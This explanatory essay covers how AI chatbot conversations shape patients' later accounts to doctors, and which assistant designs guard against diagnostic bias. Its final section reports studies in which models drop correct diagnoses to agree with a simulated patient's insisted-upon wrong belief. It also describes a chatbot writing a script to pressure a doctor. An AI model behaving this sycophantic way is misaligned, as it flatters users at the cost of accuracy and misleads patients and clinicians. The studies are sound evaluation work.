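# How earlier conversations with AI assistants shape later expert advice, and whether assistants should plan for it

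## How a first explanation travels from a chat to a consulting room

Many people now describe a symptom, a dispute or a low mood to an AI assistant before they take it to a doctor, a lawyer or a therapist. The assistant usually offers an explanation, and the person brings some of it to the appointment. Professionals have long received second-hand, partly interpreted accounts from relatives, nurses, referring colleagues and web searches. Since the 1970s, psychologists and physicians have developed terms for the ways a first account can distort a later judgement. Most of these terms concern medical diagnosis, where researchers can count errors because a later scan or autopsy often reveals the right answer.

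In InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), an explainer for Australian doctors, the general practitioner and AI researcher David Fraile-Navarro points out that a search engine returns links, while an AI assistant gives a full explanation, right or wrong, based on the history the patient has typed in.

### How many people ask an assistant first

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 32% of those aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those 65 or older, the group that sees doctors most.

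Other national polls are close to Pew's, though each asked about a different period. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in a poll published in March that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% asking about physical health and 16% about mental health. A separate KFF (2026) poll, with interviews in May, put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% in June 2024. Raynes and Maese reported 25% in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, based on Gallup interviews in late 2025. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, puts that at more than 66 million people.

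Among those who had used AI for physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Multiplying this by the share of adults who had used AI this way gives about 17% of all adults who consulted an assistant and then a clinician about a physical complaint. The same calculation for mental health gives about 7%. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users said they used AI to research on their own before seeing a doctor, which implies a similar figure, around 15% of adults. However, this is a stated reason, and nobody checked it against booked appointments.

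The best worldwide figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports, from counts of message data, that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare in a given week, or over 200 million people, and that more than 40 million ask every day. OpenAI's survey of American adults is harder to use, because it found that three in five had used AI for health within three months, about twice the share that national polls find over a year.

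People still seldom turn to an AI assistant first for health information. When YouGov asked Americans where they turn first, 8% named AI tools, 24% search engines and 22% healthcare professionals. AI tools and search engines are now harder to separate, because search engines show AI-written summaries above their results, and 55% of the people in Gallup's poll who used AI for health had used such summaries. Even so, many people probably already have an explanation in mind when they consult an assistant, from a search, a relative or an earlier illness.

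### A breathless man of sixty

Suppose a 60-year-old man has been diagnosed with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs and legs. After a long flight he is short of breath, and he asks an AI assistant, "is my heart failure getting worse?"

It may well be, but hours of sitting still also slow the blood in the leg veins, where a clot can form, break loose and lodge in the arteries of the lung. This is a pulmonary embolism. It also causes breathlessness and can kill quickly, and it needs drugs that stop clotting, whereas worsening heart failure needs drugs that drain fluid. Heart failure itself raises the risk of clots, so his old diagnosis is no reason to rule out an embolism. A careful doctor would include both in the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, but the man asked only about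 heart failure.

His subject is common. Google researchers collected 866 conversations from adults using an AI system to prepare for a medical visit. Cardiovascular conditions came up most often, in 14% of the conversations, according to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026).

### Anchoring, framing, premature closure and diagnostic momentum

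Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first piece of information and adjusting too little to what comes later. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in a 1974 *Science* article on judgement under uncertainty. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

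The wheel carried no information about Africa, so any influence it had was a mistake. But an earlier diagnosis is often right, and a doctor who ignored it would be throwing evidence away. The mistake in the medical case is giving it too much weight, which is harder to detect because one has to know how much weight it deserved.

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, applied this research to medicine in a series of catalogues of the biases that mislead clinicians. An adapted version of his 2003 list, Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, has 32 entries, including all four terms in the heading above. Croskerry defines anchoring slightly more narrowly than Tversky and Kahneman do, as locking on to a striking feature of the patient's first presentation and failing to revise the impression as later information comes in. The anchor in his definition is a symptom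 or sign, but when a patient arrives with a chatbot's explanation, it can be someone else's conclusion.

Framing is the way a problem is first described, including which explanation is named and which facts are put forward. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known work on framing, from 1981, dealt with choices whose outcomes could be worded as losses or as gains. In his entry on framing, Croskerry says a doctor may see a risk differently when told the chance of death than when told the chance of survival. He also uses the term more broadly, warning physicians to notice how patients, nurses and other doctors frame a problem for them.

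Premature closure means accepting an explanation before checking the alternatives. Croskerry blames it for a high proportion of missed diagnoses and summarizes it with the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) trace it in part to what they call an unpacking failure, in which the clinician doesn't draw out enough information to see the other possibilities.

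Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a tentative diagnosis to be treated as more certain each time it is passed on. In Croskerry's account, labels grow "stickier and stickier" as they pass through patients, paramedics, nurses and physicians, until a possibility is treated as definite and the alternatives are no longer considered. He included patients in this list two decades before anyone could bring a chatbot's opinion to an appointment.

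A doctor can become more certain of a diagnosis without any new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heart failure and a clot are the only two candidates and that the man's history and symptoms make heart failure four times as likely. The clot then has a probability of 20%. The assistant receives those facts and answers that heart failure is the likelier cause. The man then tells the doctor the same facts and the assistant's conclusion. If the doctor counts that conclusion as a separate piece of evidence of equal strength, the odds of heart failure rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the probability of a clot drops to about 6%, even though the assistant based its conclusion only on facts the doctor also has.

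The running example also shows how the four terms differ. The framing is the question "is my heart failure getting worse?", which leaves out the flight. A doctor who hears about the flight but still underestimates the chance of a clot because heart failure came up first is anchored. A doctor who raises the dose of the fluid-draining drug and looks no further has closed prematurely, and could have done so on their own hunch, without any prompting from the patient. Momentum involves more than one party, and has occurred when "maybe it's my heart" has become "worsening heart failure" in the notes with no test in between.

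A catalogue of this kind describes errors without measuring how common they are, and Relias Media acknowledges that the entries in its version overlap considerably. Croskerry and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians in internal medicine, emergency medicine and family practice misdiagnose about 10 to 15% of cases, and that about three quarters of diagnostic failures appear to have a cognitive origin. Neither estimate shows how many errors began with the patient's own account. Experiments on inherited diagnoses, which an expert receives from someone else before examining the case, are better evidence on that point.

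### The route in four steps

The man describes his problem to the assistant, the assistant replies, he retells the problem to the doctor, and the doctor makes a decision. Each of these four steps can add or remove details, or make a guess sound more certain. Researchers have mostly studied the steps one at a time, although a field experiment in China has now given patients a chatbot to use before hospital visits.

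**The user describes the problem.** The man has noticed breathlessness, but he asks about heart failure, which adds an explanation to the symptom. He leaves out the flight, which he has no reason to think medical, and perhaps an aching calf. Many users supply documents too. In KFF's March poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. OpenAI also began letting American users connect their medical records directly, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Records fill many gaps, but this man's would tilt the description further towards heart failure, because they would document years of it and contain nothing about last week's flight. The person typing may also not be the patient, in which case the assistant starts from an observer's version of the symptoms. OpenAI estimated that Americans sent more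 than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about someone else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

**The assistant replies.** It can list the signs of worsening heart failure, which repeats the man's guess back to him in fluent medical prose. Or it can ask what he was doing before the breathlessness began, learn of the flight, name the clot and tell him to seek urgent care. OpenAI's report gives an example of this better kind of reply. A woman in San Francisco described her mother's sudden loss of vision, which the family in Indonesia had put down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible blood-pressure emergency and stroke, a blood-pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose the story, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a reply can overturn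 the explanation that came with the question.

The assistant that Tan and colleagues tested gathers context, explains what is likely to happen at the visit, gives general health information, builds a list of questions for the clinician and rewrites a summary after every turn. A summary like this could describe the same patient as "breathless since a long flight, known heart failure" or as "worsening heart failure", and the two descriptions would lead a reader to consider different causes.

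**The user retells it.** This step probably loses the most information, because time is short. Tan and colleagues note that routine primary care visits last 15 to 20 minutes in the United States and often 10 or fewer in Britain and Japan. The man has to fit an answer of several paragraphs, including its conditions and its alternative explanation, into the opening minute, and "it could be your heart failure" easily becomes "my heart failure is back". He may also replace his own observation, that he had to stop halfway up the stairs, with a technical term he has just learned. He may well sound surer than he did before the chat, since 46% of Americans who had used AI for health told Gallup that it made them more confident when talking with a provider. Confidence helps a patient who has something important to report, but it also makes a wrong guess more persuasive.

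Patients also tend not to mention that an explanation came from an AI. Emily Kirkpatrick, a clinical lecturer in Adelaide, told InSight+ that she could remember only one patient who had volunteered that they had used AI, although her patients readily say so when she asks. This is one doctor's recollection, and no survey data supports it. If it holds more widely, though, many doctors mistake the assistant's explanation for the patient's own impression.

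A first explanation can also affect where a patient seeks care. Croskerry's catalogue includes triage cueing, in which the first sorting of patients shapes everything that follows, and he counts patients' own decisions about where to go as part of that sorting. A man who believes his heart failure is worse may ring his heart clinic for an appointment next week, while one who fears a clot goes to an emergency department tonight. Some people skip care, and 14% of recent users told Gallup that AI information had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past month.

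**The expert judges.** The doctor can repair everything that went wrong earlier by asking open questions, examining the legs, measuring blood oxygen and ordering a scan. Whether that happens depends on what the doctor thinks is worth looking for. Croskerry and colleagues stress that diagnosis includes deciding which information to collect as well as weighing it. Further evidence can correct a mistake in weighing, but a framing that limits what the doctor collects can do damage the doctor never sees. Someone looking for worsening heart failure listens for fluid in the lungs, checks the man's weight and adjusts his tablets. If no one asks about travel or orders a scan, no result will contradict the first idea.

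The man's chart lists heart failure, which also pulls the doctor toward that diagnosis. Croskerry lists a separate bias, posterior probability error, for doctors who rely too heavily on what a particular patient has had before. A chat that only repeats the chart's diagnosis may add little to this bias, while one that mentions the flight could remove it.

As a remedy, the Australian doctors advise colleagues to ask every patient whether they have used AI, then what they typed and why, and to read the conversation with them. In the case of the man with heart failure, the doctor would see his original question and anything the assistant had said about a clot that he had since forgotten.

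## Four views of what the assistant should do

One remedy is for the doctor to read the conversation with the patient. People disagree about what the assistant should do while the man is still typing. The observations-first view is that it should help him report what happened and leave conclusions to the expert. The full-answer view is that it should give its best answer at once, whether or not he will see an expert later. The structured-handover view is that it should answer and also prepare him to pass on facts, hypotheses and doubts separately. The expert's-responsibility view is that the professional and the workplace, not the assistant, should guard against an inherited framing.

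Few people have defended any of these four views as a general rule for AI assistants. Most who come close were advising patients or colleagues, and some accept the premise of one view but recommend the remedy of another.

### Observations first

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied emergency patients much like the man in the example, all with heart failure and shortness of breath. They suggest that giving physicians "general signs and symptoms, rather than specific diagnoses" may reduce anchoring. They were referring to the reason for the visit that a triage nurse writes down before the doctor comes in, and they did not discuss AI assistants. But the nurse writes down what the patient reports, and the patient may be repeating an assistant's words, so the suggestion applies fairly naturally to assistants too.

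The argument is that a named diagnosis can narrow the doctor's search while adding no facts about the man that he could not report himself. Hearing it also prevents the doctor from forming an independent judgement. If a doctor who has heard only the symptoms also concludes that the man has heart failure, the agreement is extra evidence that neither the doctor nor the assistant has reasoned badly, whereas a doctor who heard "heart failure" first may agree because of the suggestion.

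*先问AI再看医生* ("Ask AI first, then see the doctor", 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 经济观察报 (Economic Observer), comes closest to stating the view for AI. It argues that AI is most useful for helping patients give doctors the key facts, and that AI should neither judge for the patient nor draw conclusions for the doctor. One doctor told the paper that, ideally, patients would use AI before the visit to organize their questions and information about recent bodily changes and current medicines.

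The Economic Observer also describes a three-year-old with asthma whose mother typed in "allergy, asthma, cough" and night-time wheezing. The assistant diagnosed an acute asthma attack and recommended inhaled medicine and observation. Li Lan, a paediatrician in Zhejiang province, heard crackles in the child's lungs, a sign of pneumonia, and recommended a chest X-ray. The mother refused because the AI had given a clear diagnosis. Two days later the child had a high fever and widespread inflammation in both lungs. The AI's diagnosis did harm by limiting what the mother would let Li do, not by anchoring Li's own judgment. However, the mother's description had already included the word "asthma".

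Some doctors worry when a patient is certain of an AI's diagnosis, even if it is correct. The neurologist Ganesh Asaithambi (2026), in *When the AI diagnosis arrives before the patient does*, recalls a man who came to hospital with a diagnosis from an AI and showed little interest in hearing otherwise. The man may have been right, but he "had stopped wondering." Asaithambi distinguishes this from being well informed: "Health literacy opens the diagnostic conversation, but artificial certainty closes it." Mayo Clinic's *Thinking about AI to diagnose symptoms* adds that early in an illness, when several causes are still possible, AI "may jump to one answer too quickly".

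Some advice to patients partly follows this approach. Henry's *Four AI prompts to help prepare for your doctor's appointment*, written for the American Medical Association (AMA), suggests that patients ask a chatbot what the doctor is likely to ask and have it build a symptom tracker. For a stomach complaint, the tracker would record where the pain is, how bad it gets and what time of day it occurs. MedStar Health's *Why Your Doctor Is Better Than an AI Search for Health Advice* tells patients to describe their concerns and symptoms instead of only requesting a test or drug they have read about.

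Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the AMA that patients can reasonably ask a chatbot whether their wearable data contain anything their doctor should know. He is warier of asking it "to play doctor", because the answers are not yet good enough. That objection weakens as models improve, but the objection about independent judgement applies to any assistant that is sometimes wrong.

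An assistant that followed this view would ask the man when the breathlessness began and what he had been doing in the days before, and would learn about the flight. It would not tell him whether his heart failure was getting worse. It would tell him to get emergency care now and help him prepare an account such as: "I've been short of breath since yesterday. I took an eleven-hour flight the day before. I have to stop halfway up the stairs, and my left calf aches. I've had heart failure for four years." He names no cause for the breathlessness and mentions the old diagnosis last, as history.

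However, choosing which observations to report also frames the case. An assistant that asks a breathless man about recent flights and his calves is checking for a clot, and a doctor who hears an account that opens with those details will soon suspect one. Somebody has to choose, because patients include distracting details when they don't know what is important (BMJ Future Health, 2026). So an assistant can steer the doctor without naming a diagnosis, in this case towards the right one. Without the diagnosis, it may also fail to persuade the man to go to hospital at midnight, because "this could be a clot in your lung" is a better reason to go than "a doctor should look at this".

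### The full answer

One argument for giving a full answer is that some people have no appointment to prepare for. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes Jennifer Tucker, a self-employed woman in Wisconsin who routinely asked ChatGPT whether she could safely forgo expensive appointments. An assistant that saved its conclusions for a doctor would give her nothing to act on. In the same article, the patient advocate Dave deBronkart says people should compare chatbots with the health system as it is and ask, "Is it better than having nowhere else to turn?" Laura Adams, who advises the National Academy of Medicine on AI, similarly says "It's better than nothing" in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical results*.

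*Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case. Hugo Campos's elderly father had developed a severe itchy rash, and the earliest dermatology appointment was months away. Campos, a patient advocate, gave several chatbots his father's clinic notes, blood results and photographs of the rash. They listed possible diagnoses and suggested a link with the father's chronic kidney disease. Campos checked their advice online and emailed medical professionals about it, then changed his father's diet and washing routine and applied moisturiser and a steroid cream. The rash improved markedly within ten days and had mostly cleared by the time of the appointment. It might have cleared anyway, but an assistant that only organised Campos's observations would have given him no advice to act on while he waited.

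Defenders of the view also hold that people are entitled to know. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act gives patients immediate online access to test results and clinical notes, so many read them before a doctor has explained anything. DeBronkart told Scientific American that this leaves people with a "gigantic question" about what it all means, and that "The remedy is not to keep people ignorant." Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who studies medical AI at Harvard, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that "There are no downsides to better understanding your health."

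People make the same argument about law. A New York bill, S7263, would make companies liable when their chatbots give legal advice. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason (2026) that the bill unduly limits access to information, although he accepts that "AI use can lead to poor outcomes". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI* compares AI to a tutor for customers who "do not even know what they do not know". The breathless man, who doesn't know that his flight matters, is such a customer. But Frazier and the Alliance both object to a legal restriction, and neither discusses an assistant that holds back to protect an expert's later judgement.

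A full answer is worth giving only if it is right often enough. Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of The Permanente Medical Group, accepts that AI may be inaccurate, miss urgent warning signs and lead patients to delay care. But he says ordinary medicine already has most of these faults, and cites roughly 795,000 Americans a year who die or suffer permanent disability after a missed, delayed or wrong diagnosis. He sees the risks as reasons to use AI "more often and more intelligently". Pearl says in The New York Times' *Five tips when consulting 'Dr' ChatGPT* that a chatbot told about a patient's age, history, medicines and job can produce "a very specific, personalized diagnosis", which the patient can then raise with the doctor. Supporters of the observations-first view would see that as the danger, while supporters of the full-answer view would see it as a benefit, because the doctor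 may hear of a possibility that would otherwise not have come up.

The assistant would tell the man directly that his heart failure could be getting worse, but that breathlessness after a long flight could also be a clot in the lung, so he should go to an emergency department now and mention both. To say this, it would first have to ask about the past few days. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* argues that patient-facing chatbots must get much better at asking the right questions. A full answer and a good list of observations depend equally on those questions.

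Most of these people attach conditions to the view. Rodman discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies and thinks it is most useful shortly before or after a doctor's visit, so on his advice the breathless man should not ask a chatbot. Pearl, in *How are you using AI for health*, wants patients to use it with their physicians' encouragement and to have rapid access to care when it identifies something serious.

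An assistant can also confidently give advice that fits the description it was given but not the actual patient. Benjamin Tolchin, a neurologist and bioethicist at Yale, told the New York Times about a woman in hospital with difficulty breathing. Her doctors wanted to give her a drug to flush fluid from her lungs. A relative, following ChatGPT, wanted her to have more fluids, which Tolchin said could have been life-threatening. The hospital refused, and the family left to find another, which also refused. Tolchin guessed that the relative had not told ChatGPT about the woman's heart failure or the evidence of fluid in her lungs. If so, the advice may have been reasonable given what the relative had described.

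### A structured handover

Orson Xu, who has run experiments on how AI explanations sway lay people and doctors, worries about how patients present assistants' conclusions in the clinic, but does not want assistants to be less capable. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu thinks an ideal system would help patients arrive with what they noticed, what they learned, what "remains uncertain" and the questions they want to discuss, rather than announce that the AI had told them they definitely had something. Xu also wants the assistant to be able to tell a user, when it is true, "You should not rely heavily on this answer", because fluent prose hides doubt.

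The reasoning is that diagnostic momentum builds when people lose track of where a diagnosis came from. A doctor who knows that a chatbot reached the conclusion from the patient's description alone can avoid counting the same facts twice. The doctor still receives the hypothesis, in case it is a good one.

Other guides recommend parts of this. The AMA suggests that patients ask a chatbot what commonly causes their symptoms, how those causes differ and "what details would help narrow them down", but warns them never to rely on it for a diagnosis. OpenNotes, a nonprofit that promotes patients' access to their records, publishes a guide called *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs) to understand your health information*. It suggests giving the model some context and asking for three questions to take to the doctor. Only Xu's version separates what the patient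 saw, what the patient learned and what nobody yet knows.

Preparing a patient for a visit is not enough, because an assistant can prepare a patient to win an argument. Cheryl Reed, a writer in Virginia, came to believe that the heart drug amiodarone was causing new abnormalities in her blood tests, and asked ChatGPT how to convince her doctor to take her off it. The Khaleej Times article reports that ChatGPT gave her a five-part plan and a script, and told her that the approach "gives your doctor very little ground to argue". The doctor was reluctant, because the drug was meant to prevent a dangerous heart rhythm, but eventually agreed that she could stop. Reed may well have been right, but the script was advocacy, and a structured handover would have put the reason for taking the drug next to the reason for stopping it.

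AI developers describe their products in ways that fit this view but don't commit the companies to it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that the proper use of its model Claude is "helping people prepare for conversations with their doctors, not replacing them". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* lists preparing for appointments among the product's uses and states that the company does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. An assistant that only collected observations would fit both descriptions. Neither description covers how a reply should treat a hypothesis or a doubt, which is a matter for the written rules the companies give their models.

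Under this view, the assistant would tell the man about both heart failure and a clot, and tell him to leave for the emergency department at once. It would also write a short note for him to show on arrival. In the note, it would first list the breathlessness, the flight and the aching calf, then the two explanations, identified as the chatbot's suggestions, and finally the fact that no one has yet examined his leg or measured his oxygen.

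However, the labels can only help if they reach the doctor. A frightened man at a reception desk may put the phone away and say "I think it's a clot" or "it's my heart again", leaving the labels out. A doctor who does read the note will still have seen the words "heart failure" before examining him. If naming a diagnosis narrows the doctor's search, marking it as a guess may not undo that. Xu's experiments are relevant here because they varied whether people saw the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own opinion.

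### The expert's responsibility

Doctors were dealing with patients' theories long before chatbots. Alberta Doctors' Digest, a magazine for Canadian physicians, compares the AI-written health brief to the folder of web printouts it has replaced, and advises them to "embrace patient agency while guarding against algorithmic overconfidence". MedCity News argues that the clinician's role "has not fundamentally changed", although generative AI sounds more authoritative than earlier sources and the burden of communication has grown. David Fraile-Navarro, the Australian general practitioner, told InSight+ that doctors already interpret test results in the context of the individual patient, and that dealing with AI advice is now part of the same job.

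The best argument for this view is probably that the doctor has more control than the assistant. An assistant can choose its words but not what the man repeats or how much weight the doctor gives it. The doctor can take the history afresh, examine the leg and order the scan. A doctor who has learned to do this whenever a patient arrives with an explanation is also protected against explanations from relatives, search engines and referring colleagues, which changing an AI assistant would not affect.

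A patient's theory can also be useful to the doctor. Robert Shpiner, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls it "another part of your history" in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). He imagines a patient with a headache who has been reading about brain cancer. A doctor who welcomes the subject may learn that the patient's father died young and that every headache now terrifies the patient. The doctor can then address the fear directly and perhaps avoid a needless scan. An assistant that had removed the patient's theory would also have removed this chance to learn about the fear.

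Several writers turn the idea into a procedure:

- Emily Kirkpatrick, the Adelaide lecturer, told InSight+ that she acknowledges the work the patient has done before asking about the chat. Afterwards she assesses the AI's conclusions against the history, examination and guidelines, and agrees on a plan with the patient.
- *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* has clinicians ask for the prompt, the data the patient entered and the complete answer, and find out what the patient has already done about it. Only then do they ask what the patient found convincing or worrying.
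- Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' AI use in psychiatry, call for clinicians to screen for it at intake. They also describe a proposal that clinicians ask about the benefits before the concerns and invite patients to bring their prompts and the replies.

Workplaces can act too. Shpiner would like practices to offer patients their own AI service and have staff review the questions within a day or so, much as emergency nurses check the previous day's discharges. A hospital could also follow the suggestion by Ly and colleagues by telling its triage nurses to write "short of breath" and leave "heart failure" for later in the record.

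Asaithambi belongs in this group because of the remedy he proposes. He argues that an AI's certainty closes the diagnostic conversation, but he prescribes the discipline of staying uncertain until the truth appears, rather than chatbots that say less. He wants health systems to make room for that discipline, and writes that the mismatch between instant answers and slow diagnosis is "not a failure of technology".

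The man's assistant would therefore have no special duties towards his doctor. It would answer him as well as it could, and the doctor would guard against the conversation's influence. The doctor would ask what the man had typed, notice that his question assumed he had heart failure, and ask what else had happened that week.

None of these clinicians says that the assistant may ignore the visit. They tell doctors what to do and mostly don't discuss the assistant, so that part of the view is an inference from their premises. The inference is not very secure, because two parties can both have a duty to prevent the same error. For example, a pharmacist checks the dose on a prescription even though the doctor should have got it right.

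Time is the practical difficulty. Shpiner complains that doctors spend their short visits looking at a screen, and Asaithambi complains that American payment models do not account for the time it takes to reopen a closed list of possibilities. Wachter told Scientific American that he sometimes expects to spend the first 10 of his 15 minutes "talking the patient down" from a chatbot's advice. If the patient never mentions the chatbot and nobody asks, the doctor will not know to guard against its influence.

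### Where the views part

All four views would have the man in an emergency department tonight, provided somebody finds out about the flight. They part on five questions.

The framing may form before the chat begins. The man was thinking of heart failure before he opened the app, and Li Lan's patient had asthma before the mother typed the word. If assistants mostly repeat users' own ideas unchanged, withholding a conclusion prevents very little. The case for withholding or labelling conclusions is much stronger if a conversation introduces new explanations, makes people surer of old ones or changes which symptoms they report.

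Even if a patient repeats the assistant's diagnosis, the doctor may not be swayed by it. The observations-first view depends on experts being influenced by a diagnosis they hear early. If trained doctors largely discount it, a full answer from the assistant does little harm to the later consultation, and doctors already behave as the expert's-responsibility view says they should. If doctors don't discount it, supporters of the expert's-responsibility view have to show that training or a better-designed visit would change that.

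Early suggestions can influence doctors for the better, so whether they help on balance is a separate question from whether they have an influence. The answer depends on how accurate the assistant is compared with the doctor. In an invented example with 100 patients, a doctor working alone would be right about 90 and an assistant is right about 80, with independent mistakes. In 8 cases the assistant is right where the doctor would have been wrong, so its suggestion could prevent a mistake. In 18 cases it is wrong where the doctor would have been right, so its suggestion could cause one. If the assistant were as accurate as the doctor, there would be 9 cases of each kind.

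The result then depends on how well the doctor tells good suggestions from bad ones. With the less accurate assistant, a doctor who accepted half of the good suggestions and a tenth of the bad ones would gain 4 correct diagnoses and lose about 2, while one who accepted half of both would gain 4 and lose 9. Pearl could therefore be right to be confident about some doctors or assistants, and Ly and colleagues right to be cautious about others.

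The structured-handover view depends on whether a better handover works. The patient has to keep the parts of the note separate until the appointment, the doctor has to find time to read them, and the label "chatbot's guess" has to change how much weight the doctor gives the guess. If any of these fails, the note is either useless or another way of delivering a diagnosis.

The last question is whether the assistant should look ahead to a later doctor's visit at all, and evidence alone cannot settle it. The assistant often cannot tell whether a visit will follow. It also works for the man who asked, and he did not ask it to protect his doctor's reasoning. But he presumably wants the right diagnosis more than a quick reply, and helping his doctor think clearly is one way to get it. Answering the man and protecting the doctor's judgement conflict when the reply that would best protect that judgement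 leaves out something the man wanted to know.

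## How the conversation shapes what the user believes and reports

The breathless man brought his own guess to the chat. Researchers have studied in some detail how assistants respond to such guesses, mostly with simulated patients. They know much less about how the conversation affects the account a real patient later gives.

### When the patient already has a theory

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes or wants to hear. In a medical conversation, this agreement can make a patient's guess look like a second opinion.

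*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much a patient's wrong guess lowers a model's accuracy. A language model played the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In the neutral version, the patient described the whole case evenly. In the biased version, the patient believed a plausible wrong answer throughout three rounds of conversation, stressing the symptoms that fitted it and playing down the rest. The model being tested then chose one of four answers.

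All six models did 7 to 39 percentage points worse with the biased patient. The last two columns of the table give the results when a second model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and chose the answer instead.

| Model holding the conversation | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Neutral patient, o1-mini decides | Biased patient, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
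| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing among four options. The share of wrong answers that matched the patient's belief ranged from 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options.

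Zuo and colleagues tried to fix the problem with three instructions to the models. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to watch for bias in what the patient said gave mixed results. Telling them to separate objective facts from subjective content lowered accuracy in four of the six models. This last result is a small reason to doubt the structured-handover view, because an assistant would have to separate the two in much the same way to write its note. The researchers suspect models struggle to spot bias because a biased account mixes it with medically plausible descriptions of symptoms.

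Handing the final decision to o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, worked far better. With the biased patient, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for five of the models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. But o1-mini was also better at diagnosis than the models it replaced, and it raised accuracy with the neutral patient too. Its accuracy was still 5.5 to 14.8 points lower on transcripts with the biased patient than on those with the neutral one. When o1-mini held the conversations itself, the drop was only about 2 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. The patient's framing therefore seems to have affected o1-mini's diagnoses partly through conversations that other models had conducted, which Zuo and colleagues also consider likely.

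The six models date from 2024, and the simulated patients were unusually stubborn and used textbook terms. The researchers say their design may overstate the effect in ordinary conversations.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. The nine included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen because free users of the two most popular chat assistants were getting them at the time. In each conversation, a model read one of 1,391 cases and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a belief for three turns without adding any medical information, so new evidence could not explain a change of diagnosis. The researchers also varied how wrong the belief was, from a close alternative to the right diagnosis to a made-up disease.

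When the patient insisted on a close alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it as its leading diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. The average across all nine models was 32.1%. With the made-up disease, the figures for those two were 0% and 2.8%, although one older open model, Gemma-3-27B, accepted it half the time. The two current assistants therefore accept mainly plausible guesses, and heart failure is a very plausible guess for a breathless man who already has it.

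Counting only the conversations in which a model adopts the patient's belief understates the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of the close-alternative conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%, often to a third diagnosis that neither the model nor the patient had started with. Both models lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam cases. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations when the patient voiced mild doubt without naming an alternative. So if the man answers "I'm not sure about that", he may get a different explanation even though he has given the assistant no new information about himself.

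The way a patient argues also affects how often models adopt the patient's belief. The most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. Models adopted this patient's belief 43% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9.3% of conversations. Another simulated patient, who cited the opinion of other AI systems as a person might after asking a second chatbot, was much less persuasive.

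Manoranjan and colleagues ran the models with their thinking modes off, so the results may not hold when models reason before answering. o1-mini's small loss suggests that reasoning helps. However, the researchers cite another study in which reasoning models could rationalize users' false beliefs.

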